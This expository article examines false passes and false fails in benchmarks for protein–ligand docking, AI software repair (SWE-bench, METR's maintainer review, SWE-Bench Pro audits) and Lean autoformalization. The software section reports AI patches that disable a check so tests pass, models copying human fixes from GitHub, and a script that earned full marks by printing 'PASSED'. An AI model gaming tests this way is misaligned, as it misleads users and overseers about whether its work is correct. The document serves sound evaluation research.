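DiffDock dropped from first place to third. Of TankBind's 50 poses within 2 Å, 45 were false passes. TankBind often got the ligand's handedness wrong, Uni-Mol often got bond lengths wrong, and EquiBind tended to put the ligand's atoms too close to the protein's. Gold and Vina lost little, because programs of this kind penalise clashes with the protein and change a ligand only by turning its rotatable bonds, so a ligand that starts with sound bonds keeps them.

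The second test used 308 complexes that were not in any deep-learning method's training data. On this set, RMSD alone ranked the methods in roughly the right order. Vina placed 60% of ligands within 2 Å and DiffDock 38%, and requiring valid poses lowered these figures to 58% and 12%. DiffDock's lead on the Astex set therefore depended on both a metric that did not check chemistry and a test set that overlapped heavily with the training data, and correcting either one put the older programs ahead.

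### Repairing a pose

If a pose is nearly right but has a bent ring, a standard technique called energy minimisation can straighten the ring. It uses a force field, which is a set of formulas for how a molecule's energy depends on its bond lengths, bond angles and the distances between its atoms. The program uses these formulas to find which way to move each atom to lower the energy, and moves the atoms in small steps until the energy stops falling.

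Buttenschoen and colleagues applied minimisation to the predicted poses for the 308 complexes, holding the protein fixed. Afterwards, many more of the poses from four of the five deep-learning methods were valid. In one Uni-Mol pose, minimisation flattened the rings, shortened an overlong bond and reduced the RMSD from 2.0 to 1.1 Å. DiffDock, the best of the five, still did worse than Gold and Vina.

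*PoseX* (2025) added its own minimisation step to a comparison of 23 methods, and concluded that AI methods now beat physics-based ones at cross-docking, where the protein's shape comes from a crystal containing a different ligand. There is a good case for this kind of repair, because developers shouldn't reject a method for a fault that a little extra computation can remove.

But minimisation only moves atoms to the nearest energy minimum. It will not normally turn a left-handed molecule into a right-handed one, since the atoms would have to pass through a shape with very high energy. It also will not move a ligand to a different pocket, or turn it round in a tight one. A misplaced ligand usually becomes well-formed but stays in the wrong place. It may then pass every PoseBusters geometry check, so anyone without a crystal structure for comparison loses a clue that the prediction was poor.

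### Altering the binding site

Newer systems, called co-folding models, predict the shape of the whole complex from the protein's amino acid sequence and the ligand's chemical description, so they don't need the protein's structure. The best known is AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs released in 2024. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) cites success rates for AlphaFold 3 on the PoseBusters complexes of about 81% when it had to find the binding site and over 93% when it was given the site. Vina, also given the site, reached about 60%.

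Masters and colleagues wanted to know whether the models had learned the physics of binding, much as one might ask whether a program that predicts planetary orbits has learned the law of gravity. They started with CDK2, a human enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Positively charged amino acids in the pocket hold ATP's negatively charged tail. The researchers picked the 11 amino acids whose side chains come within 3.5 Å of ATP, and changed all of them in three ways:

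- to glycine, which has practically no side chain, so that most of what held ATP was gone
- to phenylalanine, which is bulky and water-repelling, so that the pocket was full
- to amino acids as different as possible in size and polarity from the originals

AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 all correctly predicted ATP's normal position in the unaltered enzyme. When the pocket's amino acids were replaced with glycine, all four still put ATP there in the same way. With phenylalanine, some moved it, but RoseTTAFold and Chai-1 left it entirely inside the filled pocket, and several predictions had overlapping atoms. With the dissimilar amino acids, ATP again stayed in the original site.

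The models' training data included CDK2 with ATP, so the researchers repeated the test on the enzyme MEK1 with an inhibitor that was in none of the training sets. Three of the models gave almost the same pose every time, and the fourth had already failed on the unaltered protein. The researchers then ran AlphaFold 3 on altered versions of 285 complexes. After each kind of alteration, more than half of the ligands it had originally placed correctly kept the same pose.

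Nobody has crystal structures of these altered proteins, so the reference here is what chemists would expect. Masters and colleagues checked their expectations with computer simulations of the ligand moving in and out of the pocket:

| CDK2 with ATP | Simulated probability that ATP is bound |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.61 |
| Glycine | 0.42 |
| Phenylalanine | 0.00 |
| Dissimilar amino acids | 0.00 |

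The glycine result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. In the simulation, the protein's backbone still held ATP in the stripped pocket much of the time, so a model that places it there isn't clearly wrong. The other two alterations give much stronger evidence of error.

In a second experiment, Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to glucose one at a time to disrupt its binding to another enzyme. Chai-1 moved the sugar out of the binding site after the first methyl group. The researchers count this as the expected response, but in their simulation the sugar was still bound 81% of the time after one methyl group and only 6% after two. Boltz-1 erred in the other direction and kept even the fully methylated sugar close to the original site, although that sugar's simulated probability of binding was zero.

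A co-folding model has to put the ligand somewhere, but it also gives each pose a confidence score. In the 285-complex test, the tendency to keep the old pose was largely independent of that score. Few users will replace 11 amino acids at once, but predictions can also be inaccurate after smaller changes. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) compared predictions with experimentally measured changes in shape after single mutations. AlphaFold 3 and the newer Boltz-2 both had limited accuracy, particularly for the mutations that disturbed the protein most.

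Masters and colleagues suggest that this happens because most co-folding models look up related proteins and use their sequences and structures as extra input. Changing a few amino acids probably doesn't change which proteins the search returns, so the model gets nearly the same input and produces nearly the same output.

### Ligands unlike the training data

If the models mostly reproduce complexes from their training data, they should do worse on complexes unlike those. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, tested this with Runs N' Poses, a set of 2,600 complexes released after the training cutoff of AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and Protenix. For each complex, they searched the training data for the one with the most similar ligand, pose and pocket. A prediction counted as a success if its RMSD was below 2 Å and it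 scored above 0.8 on LDDT-PLI, which compares the distances between the ligand's atoms and the surrounding protein atoms.

All four models succeeded less often on complexes that were less similar to their training data. A conventional docking program, given the measured shape of the protein, did about equally well across the whole range, which suggests that the unfamiliar complexes were not simply harder. The researchers also tested a very crude method, which fitted the new ligand to the ligand pose from the most similar training complex and tidied up the result. On familiar complexes, its success rate came quite close to AlphaFold 3's. In PoseBusters, 87% of the complexes fall in the more familiar half of the similarity scale, which largely explains the high scores on that benchmark.

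Physical validity, by contrast, did not clearly depend on whether the model had seen something similar. Among predictions that met both distance criteria, about 67% passed the PoseBusters checks in the less familiar half and 72% in the more familiar half, a difference within the margin of error. Nearly a third of these apparent successes were therefore false passes. Across all predictions, 23.4% had atoms too close to the protein and 16% had the wrong handedness.

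Boltz-1x, a variant of Boltz-1, fixed most of these failures. It applies physics-based adjustments while generating the pose, so it can correct handedness before the atoms' positions are final. But its success rate on the distance criteria was no better than Boltz-1's, and it did no better on unfamiliar complexes. Boltz-2, trained on almost two more years of structures, didn't noticeably improve on unfamiliar complexes either.

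*Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* reports more encouraging results. It tested co-folding on new ligands for a single viral enzyme, many of them unlike those in the training data. AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-2 put the ligand's centre in the right part of the site 92% to 94% of the time, compared with 83% for a conventional docking program. This is some evidence that the models don't rely only on recall of their training data. However, the study covers one enzyme, and its test is looser than the 2 Å rule because a ligand can be in the right area and still face the wrong way.

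### The models of 2026

Clashes with the protein have become much rarer in some recent models. *Few-step Cofolding with All-Atom Flow Maps* (2026), which compares several fast co-folding methods with Boltz-1x, found too much overlap with the protein in 0.7% to 3.2% of complexes, and atoms too close together in less than 0.4%. These figures use the best of five attempts, so comparing them with the 23.4% above overstates the improvement. In every model, groups of atoms that should be flat still often weren't. The paper also shows accurate poses that wrongly failed PoseBusters' distance and overlap checks because the ligand was bound to a metal or other ion, which brings atoms unusually close.

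The improvement doesn't extend to every kind of molecule. *The LiPP Benchmark Set for Modeling Lipid–Protein Complexes* tested predictions for fatty molecules. On complexes absent from the training data, AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 beat conventional docking when poses were judged by RMSD alone. When the poses also had to be physically valid, most of the AI methods did worse than Vina, as they had in 2023.

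Accuracy on unfamiliar complexes has risen sharply. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced IsoDDE, which more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the least familiar group in Runs N' Poses but still got about half of those cases wrong. The announcement includes no figure for physically valid poses, and Scientific American reported that the company is keeping the model private, so outsiders can't repeat the altered-pocket test on it. In November, a 15-person company, Geodesic Intelligence, released NovaAtom-Lite, which overtook IsoDDE on a different benchmark, FoldBench, according to 凤凰网's *10年太慢！顾全全团队叫板Dario* (2026). Colbert (2026), in *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*, describes a release of 717 new structures with ligands bound, which provides new test cases.

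A pose can be physically valid and within 2 Å of the measured pose and still be misleading. Binding depends on particular contacts, such as a hydrogen bond between a ligand atom and a protein atom, and a shift of one ångström can break a contact. In *Assessing interaction recovery of predicted protein-ligand poses*, Errington, Schneider and colleagues (2024) compared the contacts in predicted and measured poses and found that co-folding models often missed key contacts. A chemist who used such a pose to decide which part of a molecule to change could easily change the wrong part.

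Researchers now use the validity checks routinely. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) counts a pose as a success only if it is within 2 Å and passes PoseBusters. Its method for steering a co-folding model lowered the overall share of valid poses by 6.5 percentage points, but all the accurate poses were still valid, so the drop did not reduce the number of successes. The docking program *EasyDock 1.3* includes the checks as a filter that users can apply before they look at any results.

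*From Benchmark to Bench* (2026) includes the share of checks passed in the reward for a program that designs new molecules. The 12 checks cover the ligand's own geometry and chemistry but not how it fits the protein, so a well-formed molecule in the wrong pocket would get the maximum score for this part of the reward.

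## Software repair: passing the tests and fixing the problem

Chemists could add checks to the docking metric because every molecule has to obey the same rules. Programs share few rules, since what a program should do depends on what its users want. Programmers therefore write separate tests for each program, and the best-known benchmarks of AI programming use those tests as the metric.

### How SWE-bench grades a fix

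SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. People report bugs or request features there in posts called issues. A contributor then proposes a change to the code, called a pull request, which usually includes tests. If the project's maintainers approve the change, they merge it into the official code.

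As OpenAI explains in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), a model in the benchmark receives the text of an issue and the code as it was before the human fix, and writes a set of edits called a patch. The evaluator applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. Tests in the second set already passed on the old code and should still pass, which checks that the patch hasn't broken something else. The model gets a point for an issue only if every test passes, and its score is the share of issues for which it gets a point.

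A unit test runs one piece of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. For example, a test of a square-root function might check that it returns 3 when given 9. A function that always returned 3 would pass. A second test would catch that mistake, but no list of tests covers every input, so the tests only partly specify what the program should do. They can also be too strict, for example by requiring the exact wording of an error message that isn't in the issue. The original contributor wrote them to check one particular fix, not every fix that someone else might write.

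In 2024 OpenAI tried to remove the unfair tasks. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Scores on this set became standard in announcements of new models.

### Wrong patches that pass

One task comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. Under a certain setting, users who created an ordinary point got an error that imaginary coordinates were not permitted. An AI tool's patch turned off the check for imaginary coordinates under that setting. This removed the error and the patch passed the tests, but users could now create the invalid points the check was meant to prevent.

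Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, looked for wrong patches among those from three AI tools that had passed SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original contributor changed. When they ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They then had a language model write tests to expose differences in behaviour between the AI patch and the human patch, and found differences for 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference isn't always an error, because an issue can allow several behaviours. They examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% certainly wrong. They estimated that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong, which raised the tools' scores by around six percentage points.

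Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, got a higher figure with stronger tests. They had GPT-5 write plausible but wrong patches and then write tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 patches from 30 leading systems that had previously passed. The researchers read 100 of the rejected patches and found that 47 had faulty logic and 35 fixed the main case but missed others.

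Some of these rejections are debatable. In a task from the web framework Django, the patch had to pass a database password to another program as text. Twenty-five patches did not convert the password to text, so they fail if it is stored as a number. That is a real bug, but few users would encounter it. In 53 of the 500 tasks, the new tests had also required details specific to the human fix, and Yu and colleagues had to revise or remove those tests. The new tests could still be too strict in other tasks or miss errors, so 20% is a rough figure.

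### What maintainers would merge

In March 2026 the research organisation METR published a study of whether maintainers would merge AI patches that pass the tests. It recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 issues. The main results are based on the 265 patches that had passed the tests. Those patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

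The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, much as they normally do, and weren't told whether a person or a model had written each one. They either accepted each patch or asked for changes, and gave their main reason. They were to ignore missing tests, since the models hadn't been asked to write any, and they knew that the patches had passed an automated grader. Both conditions probably made them more lenient.

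They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had really merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treated this as the noise in maintainers' decisions and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. If maintainers accepted a model's patches for 34% of the issues, the adjusted rate would be

$$\frac{34\%}{68\%} = 50\%$$

This adjustment uses the first section's correction for a judge's errors, with maintainers as the judge. It assumes that they accept 68% of good patches and no bad ones. If they sometimes accept a bad patch, the true share of good patches is lower than the adjusted figure.

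After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24.2 points below their test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, but Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the differences may come from the reviewers as much as from the projects. LeadDev reported that, before any adjustment, reviewers rejected between half and two-thirds of each model's passing patches.

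METR also converted both sets of results into time horizons, meaning the human working time of tasks that a model completes successfully half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. These estimates are unstable because the benchmark has few tasks that take a person very long.

### Faults of function and faults of style

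Maintainers could reject a patch because it didn't resolve the issue or had bugs, because it broke other code, or because the code was poor, for instance too long or inconsistent with the project's conventions. In the first two cases the patch is semantically wrong because the program does the wrong thing. A patch rejected only for code quality may work correctly. It is a false pass if the score is meant to show that a patch is ready to merge, but not if the score is meant to show only that the patch fixes the issue.

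The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes the researchers as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors. The reasons for rejection varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its passing patches did not work. The main change from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus was that patches that would have failed the tests now passed them and were rejected only for quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably poorer code than the Anthropic models.

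Wang's and Yu's groups estimated that roughly 11% to 20% of passing patches behave wrongly, whereas maintainers rejected at least half of METR's passing patches. The two groups studied other systems, but if similar rates held for METR's patches, less than half of the rejections would be for functional faults.

The line between function and style isn't always clear. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a model had to route every warning message in a program through one new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly to the same place. Users would see exactly the same text, but the patch contains a latent fault: if a maintainer later changed where the function sends its output, the warning would be split in two. *SWE-Gate* (2026) turns such objections into tests where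 possible. It checks requirements that maintainers raised in real reviews, such as compatibility with existing code, separately from the requested behaviour. Many patches passed the functional tests but violated these requirements.

### How far the maintainer study reaches

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor would normally get comments and revise. Better prompting might have fixed many of the style problems. The study covers part of one benchmark and uses one piece of software to run the models. The maintainers lacked the automatic checks they would normally have, and they might also have recognised some of the human patches, since their own projects had merged them.

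The evidence that the gap was widening is much weaker than the evidence that it exists. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5, which isn't significant at the usual 5% level. When the researchers kept only the models that had been the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. So the study can't show whether the gap was widening. The newest model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old.

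### Right patches that fail

For its main result, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 issues. They found a valid patch for only one of the issues.

OpenAI reported far more false fails in February 2026, when it explained why it would stop publishing SWE-bench Verified scores. At least six experienced engineers had reviewed each of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required particular details in how the fix was written. In 18.8%, they checked for functions that the description didn't mention, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

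An example of the first kind comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue asked for type information to appear in certain diagrams. The tests import `get_annotation`, a function the human contributor happened to create. The issue never mentions this name, so a patch that puts the right information in the diagrams but uses a different function name crashes the tests. An example of the second kind comes from SymPy, where the human pull request fixed three issues. The model receives the description of only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

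Models can pass such tests if they remember the original fix. One Django task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the description for some tasks. An unfair test therefore favors a model that has seen the answer over one that works out a correct fix.

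Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, estimated how common unfair tests are in SWE-bench Verified. They gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each task's description and tests, and flagged the task if both predicted that some reasonable fix would fail the tests. On tasks already known to be fair or unfair, this method flagged 89% of the unfair ones and 4% of the fair ones. On the full benchmark, it flagged 23% of tasks.

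Next, they had Claude loosen the unfair requirements and reran 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests, and 61% passed. In one pylint task, the issue specified that the program should keep its data in a standard folder for user data, but the test required the cache folder. All 30 leading systems failed the original test and passed the looser one.

The looser test in that example accepts any full path that names pylint, except the old location and the top level of the user's home folder. It would therefore accept some wrong answers too, which is why Aggarwal and Hu call the 61% an upper bound. When they forced Claude to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed then passed, and many of those missed cases that a proper fix should cover.

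### Why both findings can hold

With only 27 issues in the sample, one valid failure is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. The projects in the maintainer study don't seem to have had unusually fair tests, since Aggarwal and Hu flagged 22 of the 95 tasks from these projects, the same proportion as in the whole benchmark.

The audit, by contrast, started from tasks that a strong model kept failing, and tasks with unfair tests would be overrepresented among those. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that such a sample can't provide a rate for the full benchmark. It does provide a minimum, because 59.4% of the 138 audited tasks is 82, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks were flawed. Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier put the share of flawed tasks at only 5% to 10%.

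The two studies also defined a false fail differently. METR counted one only if a maintainer would have merged the patch. If a strict test rejects a patch that works but is badly written, that is a false fail by OpenAI's standard but not by METR's.

The two kinds of error distort comparisons in different places. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and 20 of them have tests so strict that they reject every patch a model is likely to write. Suppose also that each model is equally good at all the tasks:

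| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct patches | 50 | 90 |
| Patches that pass | 40 | 72 |
| Patches that fail | 60 | 28 |
| Correct patches among the failures | 10 (17%) | 18 (64%) |

The strict tests lower the stronger model's score more than the weaker model's, which shrinks its lead from 40 points to 32. They also cause most of the stronger model's failures. An evaluator who looks at a strong model's failures will therefore find many false ones, but the same benchmark looks fairly sound when the model is weak.

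False passes also shrink the lead, because the weaker model has more wrong patches that could be accepted. If all the tests were fair but accepted a fifth of wrong patches, the weaker model would score 60 and the stronger one 92, again a lead of 32 points. Neither error changes the order of the models here, but only because each error occurs at the same rate for every model.

In practice the exposure varies. Yu's group and Aggarwal and Hu both rescored many of the same submissions to SWE-bench Verified, one removing suspected false passes and the other restoring suspected false fails. Combining their corrections for the five highest-scoring systems in the earlier study gives these figures:

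| System | Official score | False passes | False fails | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | −16.6 | +9.0 | 71.2% |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 77.4% | −12.0 | +8.6 | 74.0% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | −15.6 | +10.8 | 72.0% |
| EPAM AI/Run with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | −13.0 | +7.6 | 71.4% |
| ACoder | 76.4% | −14.6 | +7.4 | 69.2% |

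The errors partly cancel, and the corrected scores are three to eight points below the official ones. The leader falls to fourth, less than a point behind the systems in second and third. These figures are rough because both corrections are uncertain and nobody ran the restored patches against the stronger tests. Still, a lead of one or two points on this leaderboard is weak evidence that one system repairs software better than another. The image benchmark ImageNet offers better evidence on the wider question of whether flawed benchmarks at least rank models in roughly the right order.

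### SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. This benchmark from Scale AI has 731 public tasks in several programming languages. The tasks are longer, and people wrote requirements for each one. The best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents with access to the code then examined each one several times, and a researcher made the final decision. The auditors counted 200 tasks as broken this way, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five software engineers also reviewed each suspicious task and counted 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark, five months after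 making it.

The auditors sorted the faults into four kinds:

- tests that insist on details the instructions don't specify
- instructions that leave out something the tests require and a programmer couldn't reasonably infer
- tests that cover too little of the requested feature, so that incomplete fixes pass
- instructions that point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests

Three of these mainly produce false fails. Only the tests with low coverage produce false passes, and the reviewers disagreed most about these. The engineers chose low coverage as the main fault for 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents chose it for 4.1%. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had let through, so those could contain more faults. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, complains that OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on the individual tasks, which makes it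 hard for others to check them or rescore a model without the broken tasks.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a perfect model would get only 70 points from the sound ones. A score of 80.3% must include passes on at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of those passes would be incomplete fixes that weak tests failed to catch, and in others the model may have guessed or remembered a detail the task left unstated. A model with internet access could also look up the answer. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model copied the human fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

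The original grading setup had an even simpler weakness, because it ran the tests in the same workspace the model had just used. A script got full marks without changing any of the project's code, by replacing the Python program with one that printed "PASSED".

### Repairing the benchmark

Dan and colleagues released their repaired version in October 2026. They used AI agents to find suspect tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking every flag from the last round of audits and repairing or removing tasks. Altogether, they repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, which left 642:

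| Main fault | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions don't state | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Grading software or test environment is faulty | 228 | 19 |
| Instructions give away part of the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Tests miss part of the change | 1 | 33 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

One repaired task was to list the applications installed on a Mac. The instructions implied that if an application's name was unreadable, the program should use the name of its folder, so two of the AI systems reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test required "Sample". The engineers added the missing rule to the instructions and did not change the test. One removed task was to add a storage layer, but its tests covered only the error cases, so a patch that stored nothing would have passed.

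The engineers repaired the instructions rather than rewriting the tests to suit them. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the human fix, then tried to solve the task from the new instructions, and the repair counted only if that solution passed the tests. This is good evidence that the repaired tasks are fair.

On the new version, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks, and the weakest of 11 systems, which used Claude Haiku 5.5, solved 87.2%. Scores varied much more on a subset of 51 hard tasks, from 52.9% to 98.0%. GPT-6-Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash did about equally well on the other 591 tasks, but GPT-6-Astra solved 46 of the hard ones and Gemini only 30.

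Many of the leading models' earlier failures were evidently caused by flaws in the benchmark. But the repairs did much less to prevent false passes. The engineers added one check to one existing test and otherwise removed tasks whose tests they had found too weak. On 150 tasks from the original SWE-Bench Pro, Yu and colleagues' stronger tests had lowered scores by 16.5 points on average. So a score of 99.4% probably still includes some patches that don't fully work, and it was achieved with instructions that now state more of what the tests check.

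### Evidence from newer models

Lu and colleagues' benchmark, FrontierCode, tests whether patches from newer models than those in the maintainer study are good enough to merge. Their company, Cognition, makes a coding agent. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped write the tasks and listed the faults for which they would refuse a patch. A patch with any of those faults scores zero, and other patches are marked on tests, style and similar criteria. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. These low scores don't measure how often wrong patches pass tests, because the tasks are deliberately hard and the marks depend partly on style. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition has since moved to version 2.0.

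In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet looked more directly at function by having ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious and complicated security flaws. The models rarely closed every known route of attack without also changing how the program behaved. Sometimes they added a fragile check that passed the tests but left the underlying flaw in place, much like the SymPy patch. Six difficult cases can't show how often this happens in ordinary repairs.

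One maintainer's account of one project suggests that ordinary AI repairs have improved. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains a terminal program library called SwiftTerm, estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he writes that AI fixes went from plainly wrong to roughly right within about a year.

A maintainer's approval can also be mistaken. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 AI and 5,044 human pull requests merged in the same projects over the same period. The odds of later needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for the AI changes as for the human ones. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged AI patches meant to make programs run faster. Nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower.

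## Formal mathematics: statements that compile but mean something else

A mathematical proof covers every case, whereas a unit test checks a program on only a few chosen inputs. A computer can check a proof if it is written in a precise enough language, such as Lean. The user writes a statement, such as "for all whole numbers a and b, a + b = b + a", followed by a proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from definitions, earlier theorems and axioms (the basic assumptions of mathematics). A file compiles if Lean finds no errors in it.

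If the kernel accepts a proof, the proof establishes the formal statement. This guarantee is very strong, though bugs elsewhere in the software can undermine it. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since fixed, that allowed a short, nonsensical proof to pass, although the problem was visible in a list of the axioms the proof used.

Lean's kernel can't check that the formal statement is the one the mathematician had in mind. According to Lean's reference manual, an accepted proof is meaningful only if the user believes that the two match. So if the metric is whether a file compiles, a false pass is a file that compiles but states something other than what the mathematician meant.

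Autoformalization is the use of a program, now usually a language model, to translate ordinary mathematics into a language like Lean. Sometimes the model translates only the statement and writes the placeholder `sorry` in place of the proof. Researchers often report the compilation rate, the share of a model's outputs that compile. For a statement without a proof, compiling shows little more than that the grammar is right, so even a false statement can compile.

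Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in his Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Buzzard's Lean version looks right, but its variables are natural numbers, which include 0 in Lean. Setting a, b and c to 0 gives 0 + 0 = 0, so the statement is false. The statement still compiles, although no proof of it would compile.

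### Small slips in translation

Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0. The statement "n − 1 is less than n" is true of every integer, but for the natural number 0 it becomes "0 is less than 0" in Lean, which is false. No model could therefore prove the statement for all natural numbers. The same convention makes some absurd statements provable, such as "some number is equal to itself minus 1". *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) instructs its model judges to fail a translation if a subtraction like this changes what the statement means.

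A mistranslation can also make a theorem trivial. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a translator instead writes "every even prime greater than 2 is the sum of two primes". No even prime is greater than 2, so the statement has no cases to check and is vacuously true. The proof takes a few lines, because assuming such a number exists leads to a contradiction, from which anything follows. In practice the contradiction is usually harder to see, because it comes from several hypotheses that each look reasonable.

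Functions with a default value can cause a similar problem. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) discusses a Lean function that returns the least element of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. With this function, one could prove that the least even prime greater than 2 is below 10.

Textbook sentences are sometimes incomplete. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) considers "every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum". The empty set is compact, but a function on it has no maximum, so a faithful Lean version has to add that the set isn't empty, which human readers take for granted. Changing the order of the quantifiers is a worse error because it makes the statement trivial. "For every point there is a point where the function is at least as large" is true of any function, since the two points can be the same. In the paper's pilot study, 19% of machine translations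 of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning.

Simple automatic rules don't catch these errors reliably. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a system whose developers kept adding rules, only for another bad file to get through each time:

- an empty file compiled
- a file defined "congruent number" as simply `True`
- a file had a correct definition but no theorem
- a file contained a `sorry` in a place the rule could miss
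- a file had correct definitions but stated only half of the theorem

### Testing a theorem by what depends on it

*Benchmarking Testing in Automated Theorem Proving* (Kim, Han and Hwang, 2026) adapts a method from software engineering. When engineers replace one component of a program, they check that the components that use it still work. Theorems in a mathematical library also depend on each other, so if a model rewrites one with the wrong meaning, the proofs of later theorems that use it should break. The paper calls these later theorems successors.

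Suppose the task is to state and prove that a + b = b + a, and the model writes a + b = a + b instead. This statement is true and compiles, but a later proof that uses the theorem to swap two numbers will fail.

Kim and colleagues took 2,206 problems from five Lean projects. Each problem was a theorem or definition, and an average of 41 other parts of the project, called its successors, depended on it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 described each original in ordinary language. The model under test received the description, the required name and the surrounding code, including successors in the main experiment, and wrote its own Lean version. The researchers then replaced the original with this version and recompiled the successors. The version passed only if every successor compiled.

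They tested 18 models. A "Hard" subset of 389 problems required the model to supply a proposition as well as a proof. These are some of the results:

| Model | Full set: compiles | Full set: passes | Hard: compiles | Hard: passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.3% | 38.9% | 46.0% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 37.7% | 68.3% | 3.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | 88.7% | 36.6% | 75.6% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.9% | 24.8% | 6.4% | 1.3% |
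| Llama-3.1-70B | 65.4% | 37.0% | 20.1% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-v2-7B | 62.2% | 30.0% | 35.5% | 3.2% |
| Goedel-Prover-v2-32B | 74.6% | 31.0% | 54.6% | 3.2% |

GPT-5-nano had the highest compilation rate of all 18 models on both sets, but on the Hard problems it passed the tests a third as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

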